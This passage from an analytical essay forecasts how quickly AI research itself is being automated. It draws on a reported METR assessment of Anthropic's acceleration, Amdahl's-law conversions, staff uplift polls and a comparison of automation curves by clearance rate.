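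Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though factors of 1.3 and 3 are both possible, and that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. METR warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

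Converting this to a share of tasks requires a rule for how much faster research goes when researchers work faster. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.55. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made research 1.8 times as fast. For that, researchers must be 2.9 times as fast, which corresponds to 66% automation under Amdahl's law. This is close to the estimate from code output, but METR's low and high figures correspond to 32% and 82%.

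Kwa's February equation instead implies 95% automation, since with α = 0.2, raising the pace of research 1.8-fold takes 19 times as much labour. The exponent is smaller because it applies to extra staff working in parallel, not to the same staff working faster. So even with a perfect measurement of the acceleration, AI could be in the middle of the curve or far into its tail.

METR also collected informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for another model a few months earlier. Anthropic's survey in March 2026 had a median of 4. Under Amdahl's law, uplifts of 4, 6 and 12 mean the share of work left to humans fell from 25% to 17% to 8%. These figures suggest the clearance rate is rising, whereas the code output suggested it was falling. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little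 effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up isn't the same as the company's.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of what METR saw also had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

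METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has no confidence in this conclusion. The finding is at most weak evidence against a long tail, since models can also keep improving on well-specified tasks while people go on doing the poorly specified ones.

### What would separate the curves

The clearance rate is the best way to tell the curves apart, because how it changes after 50% automation depends on the curve. The table gives each curve's clearance rate as a multiple of its value at 50%. The last row uses the earlier mixture, in which 90% of tasks follow a thin-tailed power law and 10% a thick-tailed one.

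| Curve | At 50% | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Logistic with 105% ceiling | 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Bell-curve thresholds | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary logistic | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Pareto | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture of easy and hard tasks | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

By 80% automation, a forecaster with good data could tell a straight line from a logistic, and either of them from a Pareto curve. The three S-curves are still close together at 90%. At 99%, the rate is 3.3 times its starting value on the bell curve and twice its starting value on the ordinary logistic, but by then the forecaster would already know most of the answer.

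It is easier to track how much compute each halving of the remaining work takes. In the opening example, with d = 1.5 OOMs, going from 50% to 75% automation takes about 1.2 OOMs on both the straight line and the logistic. Going from 75% to 87.5% then takes 0.6 OOMs on the line (about seven months at 1.1 OOMs a year) and 0.9 OOMs on the logistic (about ten months). On the Pareto curve, each halving takes 2.2 OOMs, or two years.

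A three-month difference would be hard to detect in data like Anthropic's. Suppose AI can fully perform 90% of the 378 categories, and each of the remaining 38 has an even chance of being automated during the next OOM. If the categories are independent, the number automated could easily be anywhere from 13 to 25. The clearance rate at the top of that range is 2.6 times the rate at the bottom, so the range is wide enough to fit both the logistic curves and the bell curve. A longer list would help, but only if its tasks aren't all held up by the same few obstacles.

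Kwa's idea of giving current work to older models is probably the best test available. It holds the tasks constant and varies only the model, so changes in how people delegate can't distort the slope. Testing several generations of models would give several points on the curve. However, the test can cover only the part of the curve that AI has already reached, and it can't distinguish between tasks that no model can do.

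Uplift becomes a better measure of automation as automation rises. Between 18% and 22% automation, Amdahl's multiplier rises only from 1.22 to 1.28, a difference no existing study could detect. Between 88% and 92%, it rises from 8.3 to 12.5. But if the multiplier stops rising, AI might be stuck on the remaining tasks, or the company might not have enough compute to run AI on the tasks it can already do. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving a few teams far more compute for running agents. If output rises, AI labour was in short supply, and if it doesn't, human work is probably the bottleneck.

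*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the path of automated AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If the automation curve is a straight line, for example, progress can still be slowing at 80% automation and accelerate only near the end.

Even very high uplift can't confirm that the curve reaches 100%, for the reason the AI Futures Project's commenter gave. The AL5 level on Anthropic's index comes closer to the evidence the commenter wanted, because it covers work that AI does alone. In August 2026, none of Anthropic's measured work had reached that level.
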